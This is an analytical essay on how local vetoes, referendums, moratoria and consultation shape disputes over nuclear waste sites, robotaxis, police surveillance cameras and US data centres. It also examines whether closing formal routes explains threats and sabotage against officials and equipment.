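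### Five kinds of local power

Under a binding veto, a project can't go ahead unless a local body, usually the council, agrees. In a referendum, residents vote on the project, and the result may be binding or advisory. A moratorium is a temporary ban on approving a type of project, usually while the council writes rules for it, and many American counties have used one against data centres. A permit condition is a term the project must meet to go ahead, such as a noise limit. Consultation alone means somebody must ask for residents' views but may then ignore them.

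Suppose a company would earn 100 by building in one town and 70 at its next-best site, so it would lose 30 if the town refused. The project would do 20 worth of harm to residents through noise, traffic and worry.

| Power | What residents can do | What they can win |
|---|---|---|
| Binding veto | Refuse for good | Up to 30 |
| Binding referendum | Refuse for good, by majority | Up to 30, on terms that suit most voters |
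| Moratorium that costs the company 5 | Delay | Up to 5, and time to write rules |
| Permit condition | Set terms the law allows | Less harm, but no right to refuse |
| Consultation alone | Give opinions | Whatever the company will pay for goodwill |

With a veto, a payment of 25 leaves residents 5 better off than if the company had stayed away, and the company 5 better off than if it had gone elsewhere. With only a moratorium, residents end up at least 15 worse off. A veto also makes the company negotiate before it commits money to the site.

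A referendum strengthens the council's bargaining position, because the council can truthfully tell the company that voters will reject a poor offer. But if a hundred households beside the site bear most of the harm and the whole town shares the payment, the majority can vote yes and leave those households worse off.

### Nuclear waste in five countries

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the host municipality a veto that the government can't override. Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear power producers, studied four sites for burying spent fuel. Support was higher in the two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, and Posiva chose one of them, Eurajoki. Posiva also agreed to rent a manor house from the municipality and lend it money to build a home for the elderly. Eurajoki's council approved the repository in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, and parliament ratified the decision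 the next year by 159 to 3.

Swedish municipalities also have a veto, though the law lets the government override it in narrow circumstances for nuclear waste. SKB, the industry's waste company, first looked at sites in the north, but left after voters rejected it in Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997. It then turned mainly to places with nuclear plants. In 2009 it promised up to 2 billion kronor for local development to the two finalists, Östhammar and Oskarshamn. Three-quarters of the money would go to the one it did not choose, which made it hard to say that the winner had sold its consent. SKB chose Östhammar, whose council gave final approval in 2020 by 38 votes to 7.

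In 2010 Canada asked for communities willing to host a nuclear waste site, and 22 came forward. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization promised to build only with a willing host. In October 2024 the municipality of South Bruce, Ontario, voted yes by a margin of 78 votes, but the organisation chose a site in the north-west of the province after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed. Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because the organisation had not accepted it as a host. The right to refuse does little for a community that the organisation does not recognise as a host.

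In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 let a state object to a repository but allowed Congress to override the objection by simple majorities. In 1987 Congress dropped every candidate site except Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The governor objected in April 2002, and by July both houses had overridden him. Nevada sued, refused water permits and lobbied, and the project lost its funding after one of the state's senators became majority leader. The country still has no repository for its spent fuel, and the government has paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take it.

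Overriding Nevada therefore failed, but it didn't lead to sabotage. The state had lawyers, senators and a realistic hope of winning, so it still had lawful routes after losing the main one. In West Germany, the state of Lower Saxony named Gorleben as a disposal site in 1977 without local consent, and the result fits the claim about closure better. When trains began bringing waste to a nearby store in the 1990s, thousands of people blocked the tracks, and some damaged rails and overhead lines. A new search excluded Gorleben in 2020. Germany also had a more militant anti-nuclear movement than the other four countries, so the lack of a local veto can't fully explain the sabotage.

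The Finnish and Swedish host towns were unusual too, because many of their residents worked at a nuclear plant or knew someone who did. Their consent is weak evidence of how a town without such ties would respond to a company it had never heard of.

### Money and trust

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in central Switzerland who lived near a possible repository for less radioactive waste. Of 305 residents, 50.8% said they would accept it. When the question included an annual payment to every resident, support fell to 24.6%. In a second survey, of 206 people elsewhere, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), the source of these figures, the size of the payment made no difference. When the economists raised the offer to as much as $8,700 a year for those who had refused, only one person changed their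 mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had crowded out civic duty. People who would have accepted the waste because it had to go somewhere now saw a bad deal. The economists found little sign that the money had made the site seem more dangerous. However, the survey measured only what people said about a hypothetical offer.

The canton of Nidwalden rejected the repository in the actual votes, in 1995 and 2002. Parliament then abolished the cantons' veto over such sites, although Swiss voters can still demand a national referendum.

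Other studies of compensation reached different results. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, found that offering an annual payment didn't significantly reduce opposition among 1,001 Nevadans. Opposition depended more on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy. But a later choice experiment by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives did reduce resistance to a nearby repository. In gfs.bern's Swiss opinion survey, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% supported a reward for the host region as long as it wasn't excessive. People may object less to a public fund for their region than to a cheque for themselves, which would also fit the Swedish agreement.

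At a workshop in 1990, siting specialists drew up fourteen guidelines called the Facility Siting Credo. They included seeking volunteers, keeping several sites in play, guaranteeing strict safety standards and making the host better off. Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993) tested the guidelines in *Siting Noxious Facilities* by surveying people involved in 29 successful and unsuccessful attempts to site waste facilities in the United States and Canada. Trust between developer and community was important to success. Success was also more likely where residents thought the design was appropriate and met a need of their own, and public participation helped most when it encouraged that view.

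The respondents already knew how their case had ended, which is a weakness. Someone whose town accepted a landfill is likely to remember the developer as more trustworthy than someone whose town fought one off would. The study therefore can't show that a developer who follows the guidelines will succeed.

Two older programmes suggest that a town is more likely to accept a hazardous waste plant if it expresses interest before a developer chooses it. Under a 1980 Massachusetts law, developers picked a town and then had to negotiate compensation with it, going to arbitration if talks failed. No plant resulted. Alberta instead invited communities to volunteer, and in 1982 residents of Swan Hills voted 79% in favour of a plant, which opened five years later.

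### Robotaxis in California

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether such cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers for money. Cities can comment but cannot veto either decision.

By the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise wanted to charge fares for their robotaxis across San Francisco at all hours. The city's transport agency objected, and its fire department had logged dozens of cases of the cars obstructing crews. In July an activist group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, which stopped them until someone removed the cones. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion by three votes to one, and the city sued the commission in December.

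Safety failures did more to curb Cruise than the city had. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

Attacks on Waymo cars grew more destructive. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo, and someone set it alight with a firework. In June 2025 people burned several in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

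The evidence that the commission's vote led to the fires is weak. Of these actions, only the cone protests were clearly aimed at the state's decision, and they came before it and damaged nothing. The Los Angeles protesters were angry about something else. In Chandler, Arizona, residents threw rocks at Waymo's test vehicles and slashed their tyres in 2017 and 2018, although the city government had welcomed the company. A driverless car is easy to stop, has nobody in it to fight back and belongs to a large corporation, which may explain much of the damage in any city.

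Reports of burning cars also need checking one by one, because a fire is not always an attack. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos that had run out of charge blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that one caught fire because it drove over a lit firework. But *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandals attacking a car with a passenger trapped inside, and Los Angeles police arrested a man that month over an attack in East Hollywood (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026).

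California cities still had no veto over robotaxis in 2026. A 2024 bill to let them regulate the cars failed in the legislature. A narrower law took effect in July 2026, letting police send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule. After the Independence Day gridlock, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had to ask the state what could be done. CNN found in June that city agencies and emergency crews were still struggling with problems the cars create (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). But Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to the company's own data.

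San Francisco did have power over robotaxis, but only at its airport, which it owns. In 2025 the airport gave Waymo a permit that began with employees as passengers and opened to the public only in later phases. This ordinary permit condition gave the city more control over a few miles of kerb than it had over the rest of its streets.

### Council approval for police surveillance

Since 2016, a number of American cities and counties have passed laws that let elected councils refuse police technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has counted 18. An agency that wants a surveillance tool must publish an impact statement and a proposed policy. Residents can comment, but the council decides whether the agency can buy or use the tool. If the council approves it, the agency reports every year on how it used the tool.

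*New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), an early assessment from the civil rights group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, found that the laws seemed to be giving the public more insight into the surveillance technology police were using. It found New York City to be the exception, with the weakest law and minimal police compliance. A review of such laws in Lawfare, a legal publication, found them promising but noted that vendors still used non-disclosure agreements to keep their products from scrutiny.

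Oakland's system is among the most elaborate. In 2016, campaigners against a surveillance centre at the city's port persuaded the city to create a Privacy Advisory Commission. Before approving a technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation, though it doesn't have to follow it. The council must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

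In 2025 Oakland's police asked for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose automated licence plate readers photograph passing cars and store the plate, time and place in a database that police can search. In October the commission voted 4–2 against, and in November a council committee tied 2–2. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that people expected an amended proposal to return to that committee. Instead another committee sent the proposal straight to the full council, which heard 145 speakers and approved it 7–1, adding limits on data sharing and five independent audits.

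The commission's objection got those safeguards considered but didn't stop the contract, which has been held up by something else. It was still unsigned in August 2026, and nobody who follows it closely knew why, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). The police kept using Flock's cameras, probably under an arrangement with the state highway patrol, but the 40 new cameras that the council had approved never arrived.

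The annual reports have made public the scale of the system, which recorded about 638 million plates in Oakland in 2025. But they don't guarantee close scrutiny. According to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), the commission endorsed the plate-reader report 5–0 in June 2026, finding that civil liberties were safeguarded. At its next meeting, it was due to hear allegations that two regional intelligence networks had accessed the Flock data unlawfully. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes an earlier lawsuit alleging that the city withheld documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteer seats and no full-time staff to pursue those documents.

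Councils elsewhere have refused or reversed contracts, with or without a special ordinance. San Diego approved 500 cameras with Flock readers in 2023 against the advice of its privacy board, and on 16 November 2026 its council voted 7–0 to end their use. Police lost access within a day, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a news article reposted by an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras. In September, the city of Albany, next to Berkeley, rejected a replacement contract with fewer cameras (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). Mountain View cancelled after an audit found that federal agencies could reach its data without the police department's knowledge (Local News Matters, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*, 2025).

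Results elsewhere were less clear. Alameda County, which contains Oakland, extended its Flock contract 3–2 (KTVU, *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension*, 2026). El Cerrito's cameras were still up in August 2026, after the deadline for removing them (Bailey, *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*, 2026). Denver dropped Flock in February but contracted with another supplier, Axon (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). That would satisfy someone who objected to Flock's handling of data, but not someone who objected to tracking cars.

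San Francisco tightened its rules for Flock cameras in October, but similar laws had already failed to prevent questionable searches, and a privacy advocate called the changes "performative" (Sturm, *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’*, 2026). The city's Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, and many city leaders still support it (KQED, *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*, 2026).

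### Sabotage of the cameras

*Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that people have sawn down, shot, painted and driven into Flock cameras in at least 36 states. Over the same period, at least 100 cities switched off plate readers or cancelled contracts. The vandalism is sabotage on a far larger scale than the attacks on AI executives, and it concerns something a council can change.

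Adam Heimerman, whom a Tennessee sheriff's office accuses of shooting four cameras, including one near a church with worshippers inside, gave an explanation close to the closure theory. He said that people act this way when "they no longer feel like they're being heard" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026)). But Heimerman was running for Congress at the time, so he was already using at least one lawful route. Not everyone who attacked cameras started out disappointed with local government, either. *Leftists destroy numerous Flock cameras* (Crozier, 2026) reports that anonymous radicals have coordinated attacks through a blogging platform since 2025.

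*Flock cameras are getting mobbed* (Brown, 2026) reports that people threw paint on Oakland's cameras even though the city had a commission, an ordinance and a long public hearing. They may have been angry that the council had approved the cameras against the commission's advice, or they may never have heard of the commission. Counting the states where cameras were damaged can't show whether council votes reduce sabotage, because a state with one painted camera counts the same as a state with two hundred. A researcher would need to compare the number of cameras damaged per thousand in cities where the council had to approve them and in cities where police bought them on their own, before and after each vote.

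Success might also encourage sabotage. In August Flock announced that it would shorten its standard storage period from 30 days to seven and require case numbers for searches. By then it had faced months of lawful campaigning, vandalism and reports of police misuse, so both the campaigners and the vandals can claim credit.

### Holdouts, weaker towns and loud voices

Developers' most common complaint about vetoes is the holdout, a town that refuses a reasonable offer to get a higher one. In the example above, the town can't get more than 30 because the company could build elsewhere. If this were the only possible site, the town could demand almost 100 for a harm of 20, and the project might fail while they argued.

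The number of towns that must agree matters even more. Suppose a power line has to cross ten towns, and each has a 90% chance of saying yes. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%. Suppose instead that a company needs one site for a data centre and can ask ten towns, each with only a 10% chance of saying yes. The chance that at least one agrees is about 65%. A local veto is therefore workable for a facility that could go in any of several towns, but much less so for a network that has to cross all of them. Robotaxis fall in between, because a company can serve San Francisco alone, but many journeys around the bay cross several cities.

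A regional rule can limit holdouts without abolishing the veto. Massachusetts has done this for housing since 1969. If a town refuses a development with affordable homes, the developer can appeal to a state committee, but the refusal generally stands if at least 10% of the town's homes already count as affordable. For robotaxis, a state could set the safety standard and let cities control pick-up points, emergency zones and the pace of expansion.

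The second objection is that if rich towns say no, projects will end up where people need the money or can't afford a lawyer. After the US Congress set up an office in 1987 to find a volunteer host for nuclear waste, most of the applicants for its study grants were Native American tribes. Ignace, the Canadian volunteer, has about 1,200 people and had lost much of its industry. Their consent may still be real, and it would be patronising for an outsider to stop a poor town from accepting a deal that a rich one could afford to turn down. But a town that says yes because it has no other prospects is in a weak position to insist on good terms.

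Minimum safety standards that apply everywhere stop a town from winning a project by accepting more danger. Money for independent advice also helps. Swedish municipalities, for example, could hire their own experts with money from the industry's waste fund. A lottery among suitable sites would spread the burden by chance instead of by wealth. Swiss research by Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, found that people accept lotteries only when every site in the draw is an efficient choice, which rules out a draw that might pick a dangerous site over the safest one.

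Local vetoes may also favour the people who attend meetings. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that people who spoke about new housing were older, more often male and more likely to own their homes than other voters. Only about 15% of them spoke in favour. Laws and Susskind (1991), in *Changing perspectives on the facility siting process*, also say that opponents of unpopular facilities usually outdo supporters, but they consider "not in my backyard" an unfair label. People who will live beside a plant have more reason to attend than people who might save a few dollars because of it.

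A referendum or a random survey would reach people who stay at home, but it may also weaken the veto. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved a measure that lets police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval. By then, the activists who had won the city's 2019 surveillance law evidently didn't speak for a majority. But the people with most to fear from the cameras, such as immigrants without legal status, couldn't vote, so the result is hard to treat as the whole community's consent.

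## Data centre disputes in the United States, 2025–2026

Since 2025 Americans have fought over data centres in almost every state. Opponents mostly raise the same complaints, about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, but their power over the decision varies. Some can vote a project down, others can only speak at a hearing, and a few learn about it weeks before construction starts. Over the same period local officials have received death threats, and somebody shot at a councillor's home. These disputes are useful for studying whether formal routes reduce violence and sabotage, since no other AI dispute offers as many places to compare.

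### Counting the stopped projects

The main quarterly figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects between January and March 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's lower count for April to June. For July to September, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites an estimate by a different compiler, Relae, that cancellations had risen from seven to 16 in a year.

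| Quarter of 2026 | Compiler | What it counts | Projects | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |

The table does not establish a steady decline, because Relae and Data Center Watch count different things. Data Center Watch includes delayed projects at their full value, even though companies may still build them, while Relae leaves them out. Relae's 16 projects are seven that local governments formally denied, four that were blocked by zoning bans and five that developers withdrew. Relae's average project is also more than twice as large as Data Center Watch's, either because the two sources value projects differently or because the largest projects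 are more likely to fail.

The totals for the first two quarters come from one compiler and use the same method, but the fall between them doesn't mean that opposition faded. A quarter's total depends on how many projects developers propose and when councils vote. Data Center Watch listed 843 opposition groups in the second quarter, in every state except Hawaii, and the 45 projects were more than half of the large ones it had begun tracking.

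Both compilers also have to judge why a project stopped. If a developer runs short of electricity or money while residents are protesting, the compilers may wrongly attribute the stoppage to the protest. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, so outsiders can't easily check those judgements without paying.

### Moratoria

State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and in 14 states they proposed a statewide moratorium. Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. In July New York became the first state to do so, for very large "hyperscale" sites, and presented the pause as a way to hold down electricity bills and protect the environment, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). In Texas, which has courted the industry, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects and a pause in connecting them to the grid.

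Towns and counties have started to restrict data centres before any company applies to build one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium in August although nobody had proposed a data centre there. Independence County, Arkansas, had no proposal either, but banned new projects through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Acting early makes a lawsuit less likely, because no developer has bought land yet. It also lets a council write general rules without also having to judge a particular company's offer.

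A town's moratorium, however, applies only within its borders. Superior, Wisconsin, passed one in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior's residents may hear the site or pay for its effect on the grid, but they have no vote in Hermantown. Their own moratorium may also push other developers towards towns like Hermantown.

### The November ballots

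On 3 November 2026, voters sided with restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Ballotpedia figures reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 45 contests, with the same single exception. Its *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes any question directly about data centres, even an advisory one, and treats a "no" to allowing them as a vote to restrict. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures came from citizens rather than officials, and that 77% of voters rejected development.

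The measures gave residents very different amounts of power. Ballotpedia counted five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria. In Ohio, which had 21 of the contests, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). One Wisconsin community will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

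Communities with organised opponents are the most likely to hold such a vote, so these results overstate hostility elsewhere, though perhaps not by much. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their community.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where a company was already building a data centre. The proposed amendment there would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. Voters declined to create this formal route by 325 votes to 105. The mayor, Blake Hankey, had argued that the requirements would cost too much for a small city and would also burden other businesses. Support may have been lower because the amendment could not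 affect the project that had angered people.

Opponents also gained power through ordinary elections. Ruddock (2026) describes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* how Democrats won control of the utility commission in Georgia, where data centres had become an issue in electricity prices, for the first time since 1996. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data centre construction. Ruddock cautions that voters had many other concerns, including grocery prices and corruption.

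### The shooting in Indianapolis

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" (Mirror Indy, 2026). Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home, but nobody was hurt. It was the first time that opposition to data centres in the county had turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

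Opponents of the project had used a formal route to contest it. *A councilmember backed a data center project* (Angelo, 2026) reports that officials voted 6–2 on 1 April to approve the rezoning for a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a neighbourhood partly in Gibson's district, after a public hearing at which opponents spoke. Gibson had publicly supported the project despite opposition from constituents. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that he voted for it, whereas Mirror Indy mentions only his support and attributes the approval to "city officials". If he had no vote on the rezoning, the attacker targeted a public supporter of the project rather than one of the officials who approved it.

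An attack five days after a lost hearing fits the frustration effect. But police, assisted by the FBI, had not identified a suspect when CBS News covered the case in the following days. Unless the shooter is identified, nobody can tell whether they had spoken at the hearing, lived in the neighbourhood or ever tried a lawful route. The note contains a grievance but doesn't mention the closure of formal routes.

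The organised opponents behaved as the research on moderates would suggest. Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighbourhood group opposing the project, immediately condemned the shooting and said it would not let violence define the movement. In April, organisers from the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors to expect opposition at election time, and Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) describes the campaigns that followed. The attack did not change Gibson's position.

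The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, used the shooting against the industry's critics, saying that their "increasingly heated and false language" had consequences. The Heatmap reporter who quoted the statement objected to the word "false", because data centres can damage the environment and raise the cost of living, but agreed that the mood online was volatile.

### Threats to officials

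Marshall, Michigan, is the hardest case for the closure theory, because opponents there had just won. The council passed a one-year moratorium on 3 August. On 12 August police told the mayor, Scott Wolfersberger, about a credible death threat against council members. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that police had no suspect and that it was unclear which side the sender was on. The threat would fit the theory if it came from a supporter of the project angry at the moratorium, though the closed route would then be a supporter's rather than an opponent's. It would fit badly if it came from an opponent who thought one year was too short.

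Salix, Iowa, has about 300 people. In April 2026 the town annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site that Google was evaluating, and threats began in May. In August the council postponed a vote on a moratorium after Facebook posts that, according to the mayor, Kevin Nelson, called for "various death and terroristic type things" against the whole town government. The council met a week late, with officers in the room, and rejected the moratorium 3–2. Opponents still had a lawful route, because the county was challenging the annexation in court.

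Lee Perry, a commissioner in Box Elder County, Utah, voted to approve a 9-gigawatt data centre on 40,000 acres, a project that the television investor Kevin O'Leary supports. Perry told a local station that he and his family then received threats and that police were stationed outside his home, according to Raw Story's *Red state official faces threats over project*.

When Saline Township, also in Michigan, resisted a 1.4-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, the developer, Related Digital, sued. Gizmodo reports that the township settled and let the project go ahead. Residents have since tried to push out their representatives, and in May the treasurer, Jennifer Zink, announced that she was resigning over threats, including one to tar and feather her. The Miami Herald also reports a wish, short of a threat, that board members would die of Lyme disease.

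Police have also arrested residents at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). Blaze Media's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), a column from the political right, argues that the authorities have arrested, removed and monitored opponents for ordinary political speech. Some of the arrests may have been justified, since a person can disrupt a meeting without threatening anyone. But arresting a speaker can deter people who see it from speaking at meetings themselves.

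### How common threats are

The Soufan Center, which studies extremism, followed online discussion of data centres from July 2025 to July 2026 and found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the total. Most direct threats of violence targeted infrastructure, and only a small minority named council members, planning commissions or companies. Many others were vague, attaching words such as "fire" or "kill" to "a data center" or "everyone involved". Discussion surged in April, the month of the attacks on Gibson and Sam Altman, and stayed higher than before.

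That monitoring mainly covered X and Reddit, but the Salix posts appeared on Facebook, where many small towns discuss their affairs. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) also found that some of the most threatening rhetoric arose around local decisions. The July figures could therefore undercount local threats.

Threats to American officials in general spiked in 2025, according to Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, and they often increase in election years (Princeton SPIA, 2026). Some of the people now threatening councillors over data centres might have threatened them over something else in another year.

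### Closure, exposed officials or more projects

Closure best explains Saline Township, where the threats Zink described came after a lawsuit had made the township's resistance useless. It also explains some of the anger in Boulder City, Nevada, where the federal government approved a data centre on public land in the city without giving residents a say, according to Hoplamazian (2026), in *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers*. But anger at the federal government is lawful, and people in Indianapolis, Marshall and Salix had formal routes open to them. Abrams suggested in June that moratoria might relieve some of the pressure behind violence, but two months later Marshall's council received a death threat despite its moratorium.

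A second explanation is that giving local officials power over data centres exposes them to threats. Veilleux-Lepage, the main proponent of the closure theory, also expects attackers to turn to less protected people as executives improve their security. A councillor who approves a rezoning is publicly named, has a known address and has no bodyguard. This explanation is consistent with an NBC News finding, cited by Tom's Hardware, that officials receive threats whichever way they vote. It also implies that giving towns a real veto would give both sides someone nearby to intimidate.

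The simplest explanation for the increase in threats is that there are more disputes. If one dispute in fifty produces a death threat, 100 disputes will produce about two and 500 about ten, even if officials behave no differently. Reporters have also become more interested, so threats that a town clerk once threw away now make national news. The published counts aren't enough to test this explanation. Data Center Watch recorded fewer stopped projects in the second quarter than in the first, just as threats became more visible, but disputes could still have increased because not every disputed project is stopped.

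These explanations can all be partly true. Someone may be angry because a formal route for contesting a project closed, and may target a councillor because she is easy to find. There may also be more such people because there are more projects.

### What would separate the explanations

New York's moratorium looks like a useful experiment, but it can't separate the three. Threats there might fall because opponents got their way, because councillors no longer had projects to approve, or because there were fewer projects. A researcher needs places where the rules change and the number of proposals doesn't, or the reverse:

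| Change | If closure matters most | If exposure matters most | If volume matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| State takes siting decisions from councils | More threats, from opponents | Fewer to councillors, more to state officials | No change |
| Councils gain a binding veto | Fewer threats from opponents | More to councillors, from both sides | No change |
| Proposals double under the same rules | More threats, mostly where routes are closed | More threats, mostly where councillors decide | Total doubles everywhere |

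Voter approval should be tested separately. Moving a decision from five councillors to 5,000 voters should reduce threats under both the closure and exposure accounts, so a drop in threats wouldn't show which account is right. It may still be the safest reform if either is right.

Researchers often compare towns where a measure narrowly passed with towns where it narrowly failed, because such towns tend to be alike in other ways. November's results are poorly suited to this method because they include almost no narrow failures. Of the 41 contests, 40 went the same way, and several Ohio measures passed with more than 70%. The ten or so measures that Data Center Watch listed in September as proposed but not advanced might serve as a comparison instead, although petitions often fail because their organisers are weak, and that weakness could also affect threats.

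Physical attacks are also too rare to be a useful measure on their own. Suppose officials receive threats in 20% of disputes where residents can only comment on a project and in 10% of disputes where they can refuse it. A researcher would need about 200 disputes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she counted only physical attacks, and they occurred in 4% and 2% of disputes, she would need more than 1,100 of each kind for the same chance.

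She should therefore survey officials directly, including those whose disputes never made the news, and ask when each threat came, which side it came from and what the official had power to decide. Where police identify a sender, she should find out whether that person had used the formal route. In Marshall, for example, if the sender wanted the data centre, the case offers some evidence about defeated supporters but very little about whether moratoria calm opponents.

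### Disclosure and non-disclosure agreements

Telling residents early is the simplest of the precautions worth taking whichever explanation is right. The *Fargo Forum* reported that the mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo signed non-disclosure agreements with the developer Applied Digital in July 2025. Harwood's council rezoned the land in September. Michael Swartz, who later led the campaign for the ballot measure, says residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began and that he was not allowed to speak at a council meeting. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) also quotes the company, which says it holds far more public meetings and conversations than the law requires. Both accounts could be accurate if most of those conversations happened too late to matter.

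Mayors have complained too. Kate Gallego, the mayor of Phoenix, often learns that a technology company has arrived only by reading a list of the utility's biggest customers, according to Aruba Today's *U.S. mayors push back against data center boom as AI backlash grows*.

Companies understandably want secrecy because landowners raise their prices once they know who is buying. An option contract solves most of this problem. The company pays for the right to buy each plot later at a fixed price, so it can then name itself without the price changing. A council could refuse to consider rezoning, tax breaks or a power agreement until, say, 60 days after the company had published its identity, its maximum electricity and water use and the terms it wanted. A company that then dropped out would lose what it had paid for the options, but not the price of the land.

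Elected officials should not sign any non-disclosure agreements. A mayor who has signed one can't honestly answer a resident who asks what is planned for the field next door, and when the truth comes out, people will assume the worst about everything else he said. Council staff may need to see a cooling design or a security plan that a company has good reason to protect. They can sign an agreement that covers only those documents, expires on a fixed date and never covers the existence of the project. Some states have begun to restrict these agreements.

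### Keeping hearings open

Some councils have responded to threats by closing public comment, according to Tom's Hardware. That protects officials briefly, but it also prevents the many people who made no threat from commenting, and it makes the complaint that officials won't listen true. Salix's council did better in one respect, by delaying its vote by a week, bringing in officers and then meeting in public.

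Delaying a meeting by even a week can reward whoever made the threat, much as China's petitioners learned to cause trouble because it brought results. A council can avoid this by adopting a rule before it has a dispute. The council would respond to a credible threat by changing the meeting's room, security or format, but not its agenda or the range of permitted decisions. If the police needed more time, the council would postpone the meeting to a date already set in the rule.

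Remote comment lets a hearing continue online if the building isn't safe. It also helps people who work evenings, care for children or are afraid to speak in front of angry neighbours. The difficulty is that it can bring in a large number of comments from outside the area. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in a quarter, and many of the signers probably lived elsewhere. A clerk could check addresses, hear residents and nearby landowners first, and accept everyone else's views in writing.

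The chair needs a conduct rule that officers can apply without judging anyone's opinions. For example, officers could remove someone for shouting over other speakers after a warning, but not for calling a councillor corrupt. Anyone removed should still be able to submit a comment. Arrests should be for threats, assaults and refusals to leave, since della Porta found that rough policing can radicalise people.

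### Watching the opponents

The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* proposes looking for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action. A post that wishes fire on every data centre in America shows none of these, but one that gives a substation's location and asks when the guards change shows at least two, and police should follow it up whatever the writer's politics. Threats to named officials are already crimes in many cases, and police can investigate them without a theory of extremism.

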